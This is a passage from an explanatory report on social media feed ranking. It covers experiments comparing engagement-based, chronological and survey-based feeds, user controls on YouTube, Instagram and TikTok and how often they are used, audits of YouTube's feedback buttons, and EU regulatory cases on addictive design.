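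People rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement-ranked feed would be rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. But people rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, which corresponds to about 45 times in 100 under the same assumption. The engagement-ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger and made readers angrier.

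Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Together with the ratings, this suggests that engagement ranking increased time on Twitter without giving people much more of what they said they wanted. But the ratings don't favour the chronological feed overall.

The researchers then used the answers to build a third ranking. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness.

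Nobody scrolled through this third feed, so the study could not measure how long people would have stayed or how satisfied they would have been. The researchers also had the user's opinion of every tweet in it, while a platform would have to predict most of those opinions from a few answers. But the researchers had only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them already selected by engagement ranking, and a platform could choose from far more.

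The third feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A button marked "show me what I want" could therefore give people a more one-sided feed, even if they answered the questions thoughtfully. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. The choice of tie-breaker had a large effect because a three-point scale produces so many ties.

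### Reordering feeds from the browser

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to test a ranking on its users. A browser extension can intercept the posts the platform sends, pass them to the researchers' server and display them in a different order.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of feeds on X in two ten-day experiments with 1,256 people in total. The first three days were a baseline. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and posts with at least four counted as polarising. In one experiment, the researchers moved polarising posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants, and in the other they added such posts.

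People who saw fewer polarising posts felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad while scrolling, on a 100-point scale. They did not feel calmer or more excited, and the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment. They also felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale.

The 2024 version of the study reported no statistically significant changes in visits, time spent, or rates of liking and sharing. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they saw fewer posts but engaged with them at slightly higher rates. Use seems to have fallen somewhat, but not by enough to show up in every analysis.

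The largest of the extension experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months around the 2024 US election. It compared five rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers took three of the rankings from a competition they held for ideas and added two themselves. The study covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

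| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
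| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, matched to the user's interests |

The second ranking shows how directly a designer can write a new objective. Like X's ranking, it used a weighted sum, but it took the score for bridging qualities, minus half the score for persuasion, minus half the score for toxicity. It did not include predictions of clicks or replies. However, the platform had already chosen the posts it reordered partly for engagement.

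The researchers randomly assigned each person to one ranking or to the control group for the whole experiment. They also sent the control group's posts through the same server with the same delay, so slower loading can't explain the differences.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. These figures cover only desktop use, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why X differed.

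The surveys asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The new rankings scored slightly lower than the platforms' own on an index of these answers, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the drop. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The team also suggests that news about the other party may be unpleasant, and says it never properly tested the rankings on users beforehand.

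The rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, as intended. But none of the five was designed to prioritize what the individual user would value on reflection, so the results can't show that a ranking designed that way would make people less satisfied.

### Do people leave a less engaging feed?

Platforms have a serious argument against changing the objective. If a platform ranks by anything other than engagement, people will use it less and eventually leave for a competitor with a more engaging feed, so they won't benefit from the better ranking. Twitter's internal experiments support the claim that people will use the platform less, and so does the fall of about a fifth in time spent on Facebook. A company that sells advertising would worry about a loss of that size even if nobody closed an account.

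The smaller changes in the extension experiments show that the loss in use depends on what replaces the current ranking. A chronological feed discards everything the platform has learned about the user's tastes, while a reranked feed keeps much of it because it starts from posts the platform has already picked for that person. Use of X rose when researchers rearranged its feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so X had not found the ranking that holds people longest. Companies therefore can't assume that every change to their current ranking will reduce the time people spend on the platform.

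There is much less evidence that people leave altogether. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, anyone who disliked their new feed could restore the old one by removing the extension. Many did, and only 5,294 people still had it in January 2025, but people with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group. Piccardi and colleagues found no imbalance in drop-out either. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds left the study, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. That difference could be due to chance, and the group that changed feeds includes people who moved to the more engaging one.

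Dropping out of a study is a poor measure of quitting a platform, however. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on their assigned feed. Most participants' friends also kept their normal feeds and continued to post. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, people might post less because fewer others were there to respond, and use could fall further than any of these experiments suggests. It could also fall less if writers and politicians adapted their posts to the new ranking and made the feed more appealing. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users can't measure either effect.

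The argument also relies on a link between time spent and satisfaction, but the evidence for that link is weak. Engagement ranking kept people on Twitter longer but was barely better at showing them what they said they wanted to see. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent longer on X with the new rankings, yet reported slightly worse experiences across the three platforms. None of these experiments found a live feed that people clearly liked better than the platform's own. The best evidence that a different objective can satisfy people more is still Khambatta and colleagues' experiment on ideal preferences, which used purpose-built recommenders.

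### A ranking people get and a ranking they choose

All the live experiments assigned users a ranking instead of letting them choose one, so differences could be attributed to the ranking and not to the kind of person who would select it. It also means the averages can be misleading about whether users should have a choice.

Suppose an alternative ranking makes 30 of 100 users better off by 2 points each and the other 70 worse off by 1 point each. If an experiment assigns it to everyone, the average effect is (60 − 70) / 100 = −0.1, and the ranking looks like a failure. If users can choose, and choose correctly, only the 30 switch, and the average gain is 0.6. If only three of the 30 find the toggle, the average gain shrinks to 0.06. An assigned experiment would measure −0.1 in all of these cases.

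Interviews with people who have chosen a chronological feed suggest that preferences do differ this much. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), users of Mastodon, a social network that orders most of its feeds by time, clearly disliked the engagement ranking on Twitter and Facebook. They had chosen Mastodon, so we can't infer from their views what the average Facebook user would think. A few sometimes missed having an algorithm, for instance to sift through posts after a long absence. These few might prefer a toggle to having either feed permanently.

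Experiments that assign people a ranking also leave out whatever people gain from choosing it themselves. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 74% of participants said the extension had not noticeably affected their experience. This helps researchers rule out the effects of expectation, but people who don't know that the ranking has changed can't feel more in control of it.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) let 15 people set their own objective by saying what they wanted more or less of on YouTube Shorts over ten days. Those whom the system prompted while they watched refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative. The benefit of a choice may therefore depend as much on how the app offers it as on which rankings are available.

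Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, a project that would let people on the social network Bluesky select such rankings or create their own. The people who select one will probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups won't show how much the option benefits users. The team could measure that by offering the menu to a random half of users and comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Assigning a third group to one of the alternative rankings would show whether people do better when they choose for themselves.

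## How controls on live platforms are used and whether they work

In the live experiments, researchers chose each user's ranking. Several large platforms let users change part of the feed themselves, and some of these controls have existed for years. The companies publish little about who uses them, so many of the best figures come from lawsuits.

### Controls on offer in late 2026

| Control | What it changes | Starting position | Main limitation |
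|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube watch history | Number of suggestions on the home page | History on, suggestions shown | Turning it off also ends the user's record of what they watched |
| YouTube autoplay switch | Whether the next video needs a click | On for adults | Related videos still appear |
| YouTube Shorts feed limit | Minutes of scrolling through short videos | No limit | The user can dismiss it |
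| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | Topics the ranking favours | Topics inferred from activity | In June 2026, no option for more posts from followed accounts |
| TikTok's topic and keyword settings | Topics the feed includes | No keyword filters | The feed stays endless |
| TikTok's feed without personalisation | Whether the ranking uses data about the user | Personalised | At launch in 2023, only in the EU |
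| Facebook and Instagram feeds without algorithmic ranking | How the feed selects and orders posts | Meta's ranked feed | In 2025, users could not make it the default, according to a complaint |
| Bluesky's choice of feeds | The whole ranking | Feeds run by Bluesky | Depends on whoever runs the chosen feed |

The closest thing to a capped feed on a large platform is YouTube's time limit on Shorts, its short vertical videos. According to MediaPost's *YouTube Lets Users Remove Shorts From Its Home Feed Via Timer Setting*, YouTube announced the limit in October 2025 with a minimum of 15 minutes. It offered parents a zero-minute setting in January 2026 and later gave everyone that option.

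According to Google's *Set a Shorts feed limit*, users set the limit by opening the You tab, then Settings, Time management and Shorts feed limit, and picking a time. When the time runs out, a message appears. Unless the user dismisses it, the Shorts feed stays paused until the next day, Android Authority reports. The setting carries over from day to day, but it is only a soft commitment device because users can override it. Setting the limit to zero removes Shorts from the home page, but they still appear in the Subscriptions feed, as 9to5Google notes, and users can open individual ones.

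Unlike Chirp's time limit dialog, the Shorts limit stops only one feed, so someone who has used up the day's Shorts can still look up how to fix a leaking tap. YouTube suggests that parents set it to zero while a teenager does homework and to 60 minutes for a long car trip. The limit can therefore suit different kinds of visit, but the parent decides which kind each visit is.

YouTube also has two older controls. Since August 2023, its home page has shown no suggestions to people who turn off their watch history and have little earlier history. This is close to SwitchTube's Focus mode, and it lasts until they turn the history back on. But the setting is among YouTube's data controls, where someone who wants fewer suggestions might not think to look. The autoplay switch is easier to find because it is on the video player, and it stays off once the user turns it off. Autoplay is on by default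 for adults and off by default for users aged 13 to 17.

In June 2026 Instagram extended "Your Algorithm" to its main feed (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026). The tool lets people adjust topics chosen from their activity in the app. Bell (*You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026) wrote that the one thing users could not request was more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month Instagram tested new ways to reach the tool, but Hutchinson (*Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, 2026) wrote that the tests still left out some of users' biggest requests. By November people could use the tool to opt in or out of particular topics (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

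A topic control changes only part of the ranking objective, since Instagram can still order posts on the chosen topics by expected engagement. The same is true of TikTok's controls. Its 2025 risk assessment for European regulators lists a "Manage Topics" tool and a keyword filter, according to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026).

TikTok users in the EU can also turn off personalisation and see generally popular videos instead. Tubefilter reported in 2023 that the company had no plans to offer this elsewhere. Someone who dislikes profiling could still find this feed too dull to keep using.

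Facebook and Instagram also offer feeds without algorithmic ranking. In April 2025 the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and three other groups complained that Meta made this option counter-intuitive to choose. They also said users could not set it as the default, which would mean having to keep choosing it.

Bluesky gives users the widest choice of ranking objective, because outside developers can write the ranking. A developer's server selects public posts and returns an ordered list, and Bluesky's app fetches and displays them. Users can pin several feeds and switch between them, and the feeds stay pinned when they reopen the app. One feed might show only posts about birds, and another posts that are popular with friends. The developer usually earns nothing from longer sessions, which removes one reason to rank for engagement. But users still have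 to trust a feed's name and description, as the Dutch news readers did when they expected the Wizard to know their interests. A third-party feed can also stop working if its developer loses interest or can't pay for the server.

### How many people use the controls

Chapman and Steinberg compared Meta's and TikTok's statements to European regulators with internal documents from US lawsuits that accuse the companies of designing their apps to be addictive for minors. Plaintiffs selected most of the documents released so far, so the documents are probably unfavorable to the companies, but many of the usage figures are the companies' own. More figures came out in August 2026, when four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California.

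| Control | On by default when measured? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily time limit reminder | Yes | 77–91% of users |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | No | About 1.5% of users |
| TikTok sleep reminders | No | 0.7–1.8% of users |
| Instagram Quiet Mode | No | 8.7% |
| Instagram Take a Break | No | 1.8% |
| Instagram "Not interested" | Requires an action each time | 0.029% of users |

The TikTok figures cover January 2024 to January 2025, and the "Not interested" figure covers November 2023 to April 2024. SBS reported the figures for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night, and for Take a Break, which suggests a pause after a period of scrolling.

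Other estimates of how many teenagers use Take a Break are lower. Chapman and Steinberg give 0.4%. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that fewer than 0.165% had switched the tool on and then taken the break. These counts use different definitions and probably different dates, but in all of them at least 98% of teenagers did not use the feature.

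The contrast between TikTok's reminders and its other tools is an example of a default effect, people's tendency to keep the setting they start with. Changing a setting takes effort, some people never learn that they can, and others assume that the designers chose the default because it suits most users. The TikTok comparison is not a clean test, because people may like a daily reminder better than a break in the middle of a session. MovieLens is a cleaner test, because users were randomly assigned an algorithm and most kept it.

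Companies know about default effects. Chapman and Steinberg report that before Meta launched Take a Break, the company predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it. Volichenko's team argued for turning the feature on automatically for younger teenagers. He testified that Meta refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Core metrics are measures of how long and how often people use Meta's apps. Instagram made the feature a default for teenagers in September 2024, almost three years after launch.

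A control's visibility also seems to affect how much people use it. About a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the chronological feed at the start, though it was not the default. X puts its two feeds in adjacent tabs at the top of the home screen, which may explain much of why the chronological feed is used more than tools inside a settings menu. A different feed may also appeal to more people than a reminder to stop.

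Less evidence is available for Europe. TikTok reported in its risk assessment that 2,619,937 users in the EU had active keyword or hashtag filters in March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg object that nobody can tell from this number whether the filters work. TikTok was reporting somewhat more than 150 million monthly users in the EU around that time, so less than 2% of them would have had active filters. Chapman and Steinberg cite no corresponding count for the feed without personalisation, the control from which regulators would learn most about demand for an alternative to profiling.

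### A prompt that most users had and few obeyed

TikTok's time limit is the best-documented case of a control that platforms turned on by default. In March 2023 the company introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they could easily bypass or disable. Kentucky later sued TikTok, and faulty redactions in its complaint revealed the results of an internal experiment. The time-limit prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

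That is a fall of 1.4%. An average this small could result from almost every teenager stopping a minute or two early, or from one in 20 stopping half an hour early while the rest ignored the prompt. The second outcome would be a real benefit to a few teenagers and a reason to find out who they were.

The complaint says that TikTok had three measures of success for the prompt, none of which was shorter use. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The company planned to revisit the design if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. Another document quoted in the complaint says that TikTok could accept a 5% drop for screen-time tools among groups such as minors and heavy users. A 5% drop from 108.5 minutes is about five and a half minutes, so the prompt's effect was well within the limit. For someone who used the app for four hours a day, a 5%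 drop would be 12 minutes.

TikTok said the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. Some of the documents also conflict with each other. Chapman and Steinberg cite an expert for the plaintiffs who estimates that TikTok's screen-time tools reduce minors' use by about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 at weekends. That estimate may cover more tools than the 60-minute prompt, or heavier users. Even with that reduction, a typical teenager in the Kentucky figures would spend more than an hour and a half a day on TikTok.

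The prompt shows why a default should not be judged by its uptake. When a tool is on from the start, 77–91% "adoption" means only that 9–23% of people have turned it off or never had it. The rest may dismiss the reminder every evening. In one internal TikTok study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos encouraging them to take a break. Another document attributed this to "very low friction", because people could easily skip the videos.

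A default cap might not fail in the same way, because the user would have to restart the feed instead of just dismissing a message.

### Satisfied, unaware or obstructed

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the low use of Take a Break by telling the court that "most teens didn't want it," according to The Jerusalem Post. He may be partly right. Nearly half the YouTube users in the SwitchTube survey were content with their level of control, and such users have no reason to look for a limit.

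Some users don't know that the controls exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) surveyed adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the answers to match the population by age and gender. About 94% knew of the "Dislike" button, but only 56% knew of "Not interested" and 35% of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew of "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% said they had used it to remove them. For that button, not knowing about it looks like a bigger obstacle than not wanting to use it, although people may overstate how often they use it. TikTok found that 37% of its users were aware of its screen-time tools.

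A third possibility is that platforms make the controls hard to use. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to adjust TikTok's screen-time settings. Ibrahim and colleagues report an extreme case outside recommender systems, in which no participant in a study of ChatGPT users managed to stop the company from training on their chats while keeping their chat history. Doing so required finding a request hidden in a page of frequently asked questions.

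Low uptake is compatible with all three explanations. Suppose 400 of an app's 1,000 users would like a reminder to take a break. If 37% of them know the app has one, 148 go looking for it. If 30% of the people who reach each of seven steps give up there, only 12 finish. Uptake is then 1.2%, close to TikTok's figure for breaks, although 40% of users wanted the feature. Uptake would also be 1.2% if the switch were prominent but hardly anyone wanted it.

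Surveys can help separate these cases, but the answers depend on the question. The share of TikTok users who told the company they wanted more screen-time tools ranges from 20% to 59%, depending on the expert report. Some of them may have wanted better tools than TikTok already had. A company could learn more by removing one obstacle at a time for a random group of users. If telling people about a setting greatly increases its use, many of them had been unaware of it. If moving the setting to the feed greatly increases its use among people who already knew about it, having to go through menus had discouraged them from using it.

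Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, ran an experiment on YouTube using its RegretsReporter browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button that let people reject a video with one click, while YouTube's own controls require at least two. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, people with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people without it. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active users made it too uncertain. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. The button did not significantly change how much people watched, so in this case making a control easier to use did not obviously harm the platform.

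### Two audits of YouTube's feedback buttons

The extension was mainly meant to test whether feedback changes what YouTube recommends. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) randomly assigned the 22,722 volunteers who installed it to versions in which the same button sent YouTube different messages: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In a placebo version, the button sent nothing. This let Mozilla compare the recommendations people received after rejecting a video with those they would have received anyway.

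The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. They counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgements to estimate the similarity of the rest. In the placebo group, about 2.3% of all pairs were bad recommendations.

Liu and colleagues tested the same buttons in August 2022 and got a very different result. They used sock puppets, automated accounts that behave like users. Each of 139 accounts watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as the political right or atheist criticism of religion, and part of its home page filled with that subject. The account then tried to remove the subject by repeating a single action up to 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

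| Action | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" on a video already watched | 12% (any video) | 45% |

"Not interested" was the least effective button in Mozilla's experiment and the most effective in the sock puppet experiment. But Mozilla measured what happened when ordinary users rejected videos as they came across them, whereas each sock puppet repeatedly rejected one subject and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers also had their own viewing histories, and some may have gone on to watch videos like those they had rejected, which would have signalled interest to YouTube.

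The controls also worked better on the home page than beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues' 88% figure is for the home page. In the sidebar, none of the actions significantly reduced recommendations on the unwanted subject, probably because those recommendations depend heavily on the video being watched. Mozilla also found this difference, and its overall figures combine the two locations. Someone who plays a video on a subject she is trying to avoid can therefore expect to see more of it in the sidebar, even if she has often clicked "Not interested".

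"Don't recommend channel" looks worse in the sock-puppet test partly because similar videos kept coming from channels the account hadn't blocked. Almost none of the unwanted recommendations came from blocked channels, but blocking channels one by one is a slow way to remove a subject that hundreds of them cover. This can't fully explain why the two studies rank the buttons differently, however, because "Don't recommend channel" was still the most effective option in Mozilla's study when the researchers counted only similar videos from different channels.

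The two audits have different weaknesses. Mozilla studied real users, but they were volunteers who cared enough about YouTube's recommendations to install an extension. Its percentages also come from pairs selected as likely to be similar, so they are better for comparing the buttons than for describing a typical feed. The sock-puppet audit allowed tighter control, but it used only five accounts and 50 recommendations for each combination of subject and action. For the political left, "Not interested" cut the unwanted videos from 14 of 50 to 5. Large effects like this are still convincing, but the samples are too small to establish the exact order of the actions in the middle.

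The audits suggest that persistent use of "Not interested" can clear a subject from the home page, but occasional use does much less. Most people use it only occasionally. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study of how recommenders could learn from negative feedback, analysed data in which 60% of 7,601 users flagged at most one video in every 1,000 they saw. A user who flagged one in 1,000 would have to see 40,000 videos to match a sock puppet's 40 attempts.

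Users' impressions match Mozilla's order better. In Liu and colleagues' survey, people who had used "Don't recommend channel" rated its effectiveness at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for "Not interested". Users can easily check whether a channel has gone, but it is hard to notice that a subject now takes up one place in ten instead of three. People may stop using a control that works if they can't see its effect.

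Both audits were done by outsiders and at least partly measured the effect of YouTube's controls, but they are from 2022, and YouTube may have changed its system since. Regular official audits could track such changes, but they have had trouble too. KPMG had access to the company when it audited TikTok's compliance with European rules, but it could not determine whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of such audits, KPMG could not get enough evidence to assess every change TikTok had made to its recommenders.

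### What people who chose a control can reveal

When Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of the teenagers who had turned it on in early tests had kept it on. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* notes that this is compatible with the 1.8% adoption figure. Out of 10,000 teenagers, 180 might turn the feature on and at least 162 keep it. The 90% figure covers only teenagers who wanted the feature enough to find it, so it does not predict how many of the other 9,820 would keep it if it were on by default.

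Comparing the time spent by users and non-users of a control is no better evidence of whether it works, because the two groups may have differed from the start. People who set a Shorts limit might be heavy viewers who need one, or they might already be careful with their time.

Following the same people before and after they set a limit removes that problem, but people may set limits when their viewing is unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Suppose a man watches for 60 minutes a day on average, but anywhere from 30 to 90 depending on the week. He sets a limit after a week at 90 minutes a day, because that is when it bothers him. The next week he is likely to be nearer 60, even if he dismisses every reminder. A company could report that people who set a limit cut their viewing by half an hour a day, even though the limit might have had no effect.

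Inviting a random group of people to use the control avoids both problems, and a similar random offer could test GreenEarth's menu. Suppose 2% of people set a limit without an invitation and 12% do so with one, and the invited group watches one minute a day less on average. If the invitation affects viewing only by getting people to set a limit, the whole difference comes from the extra 10% who set one. Their own viewing must have fallen by an average of 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 minutes a day. That estimate applies to people who set a limit only when invited, who may differ from those who look for one themselves and from those who refuse.

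## What regulators have found and what they would require

Platforms usually decide which controls users get and what the default settings are. The European Union has begun to take some of those decisions away from platforms through rules in force, unfinished cases, and proposals that may still change or fail.

| Measure | Stage in late 2026 | What it changes | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
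| Feed without profiling | In force | Data the ranking uses | Select it |
| Dutch court order against Meta | Appeals court upheld it | Whether a chronological feed can be the default | Select it once |
| EU cases against TikTok and Meta | Preliminary findings | Scrolling, autoplay, breaks and ranking | Probably nothing |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Scrolling, autoplay and streaks, for all consumers | Switch them off |
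| KIDS Act | Proposal | Scrolling, autoplay, notifications and ranking, for minors | Nothing |
| Dutch bill | Submitted to parliament | Designs that keep people online and push them to spend | Nothing |

### What the Digital Services Act already requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders, and any options for changing them, in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must also give users an easily accessible way to select an option and change it at any time, according to the text quoted in the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*.

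Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must explain the relative importance of parameters such as watch history, but they need not list every parameter or give individual weights, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. X's 2023 file showed that it weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, but the DSA wouldn't require a platform to reveal that. A user could learn that watch time matters a great deal and still not know which of two posts would rank first.

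Under Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the largest platforms must also offer at least one option for each recommender that is "not based on profiling". Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests. Article 38 therefore limits the data used for ranking but does not set the ranking's objective. TikTok's non-profiled option shows generally popular videos, which may still be the ones that keep most people watching longest, and the feed can still be endless.

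Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it exempts practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Regulators must therefore work out which law applies to a feed that keeps people scrolling longer than they planned before they can ask whether its design is manipulative.

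The provisions behind the current cases are broader. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", taking account of how they design their recommenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that they include turning off by default features that can contribute to excessive use. But the guidelines are not legally binding, as Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. No article of the DSA requires a feed to end, so the Commission must argue that an endless feed is a risk the company failed to address.

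### A feed choice that lasts

Article 27 lets users change their feed at any time but doesn't set how long the choice must last. In 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands set a chronological feed as their default. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case, and an appeals court upheld the order in March 2026, according to *Banning the infinite scroll* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

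Suppose a woman opens Instagram ten times a day and has to select the chronological feed each time. If she forgets once a day, she gets the engagement-ranked feed 365 times a year, probably most often when she is tired or distracted. With a saved default, she has to remember only once. Hidden feeds lasted among the Oxford students for the same reason.

The order determines what Meta must offer only in the Netherlands, and it doesn't show that people are better off with a chronological feed. In the 2020 election experiment, that feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources. But the change could help show how much it mattered that users couldn't make the chronological feed their default. Meta could publish how many Dutch users stayed on it before and after the change, alongside figures from a country where nothing changed.

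### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024, according to Scottish Legal News' *EU investigation concludes TikTok is too addictive*. It began investigating Meta that May. It announced preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 February 2026 and against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. After a preliminary finding, the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

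Both cases concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommenders. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constantly rewarding users with new content feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". The Commission says TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also says TikTok's time management tools are easy to dismiss and its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

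The findings against Meta are similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission thinks even the tools that Meta turns on by default for teenagers are too easy to dismiss. It was also unimpressed by the tips and mental health links that Meta keeps on a separate "safety centre" page.

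The changes it wants go beyond better timers:

| | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Disable "over time" | Disable by default |
| Autoplay | Among the features criticised | Disable by default |
| Breaks | Effective breaks, including at night | Effective breaks |
| Recommender | Adapt it | Make it "less engagement-oriented" |

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company ByteDance's worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. In late September 2026, Galissaire still described the finding as preliminary.

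Meta faces the same 6% ceiling. After the July announcement, Meta could examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission was to consult the European Board for Digital Services. A separate investigation continues into whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommenders draw minors into "rabbit holes" of similar content.

### How strong the Commission's evidence is

The Commission says it examined the companies' risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, reviewed the scientific research, and interviewed experts in fields including behavioural addiction. This evidence can support some of its claims better than others.

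Risk assessments are good evidence of what a company considered. If TikTok's assessment omits how long children use the app at night, the Commission can show that gap without a theory of addiction. Internal data can show whether a timer works. The Commission's announcement doesn't give the figures behind its view of TikTok's tools, but an experiment revealed in Kentucky's lawsuit supports that view. The time-limit prompt cut teenagers' average use by only a minute and a half a day.

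The claim about "autopilot mode" is causal, and the announcements cite no study that supports it. On TikTok, regulators say only that such design "may" lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. Researchers have shown that hiding a feed can help students stay on task, but trials that removed autoplay usually also changed other things, and people sometimes watched for longer.

There is even less evidence on the remedy. A feed with infinite scroll disabled by default would stop at some point and wait for the user, much like the click-to-expand design from the Seattle sessions. No published experiment has tested such a feed on TikTok or Instagram. The platforms could do so within weeks by giving a random group of users a feed that stops after 20 posts and leaving another group's feed unchanged. They could then measure how long both groups spend on the feed and ask them how well their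 sessions matched what they had intended.

The choice of measure matters because the Commission criticises Meta's tools for failing to produce a meaningful "reduction and control" of use. A design can achieve one without the other, as happened in the Chirp trial.

The phrase "less engagement-oriented" also doesn't specify what the ranking should aim at instead. A chronological feed would qualify, and so might a ranking based on surveys or one that favours credible news. Users could react very differently to these.

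Some lawyers also doubt the legal argument. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the basis of the Meta decision "contestable" and describes its significance as mainly strategic and symbolic. Because the DSA does not mention infinite scroll, a court could agree that Meta assessed its risks badly and still reject the Commission's preferred remedy.

### An off switch for adults

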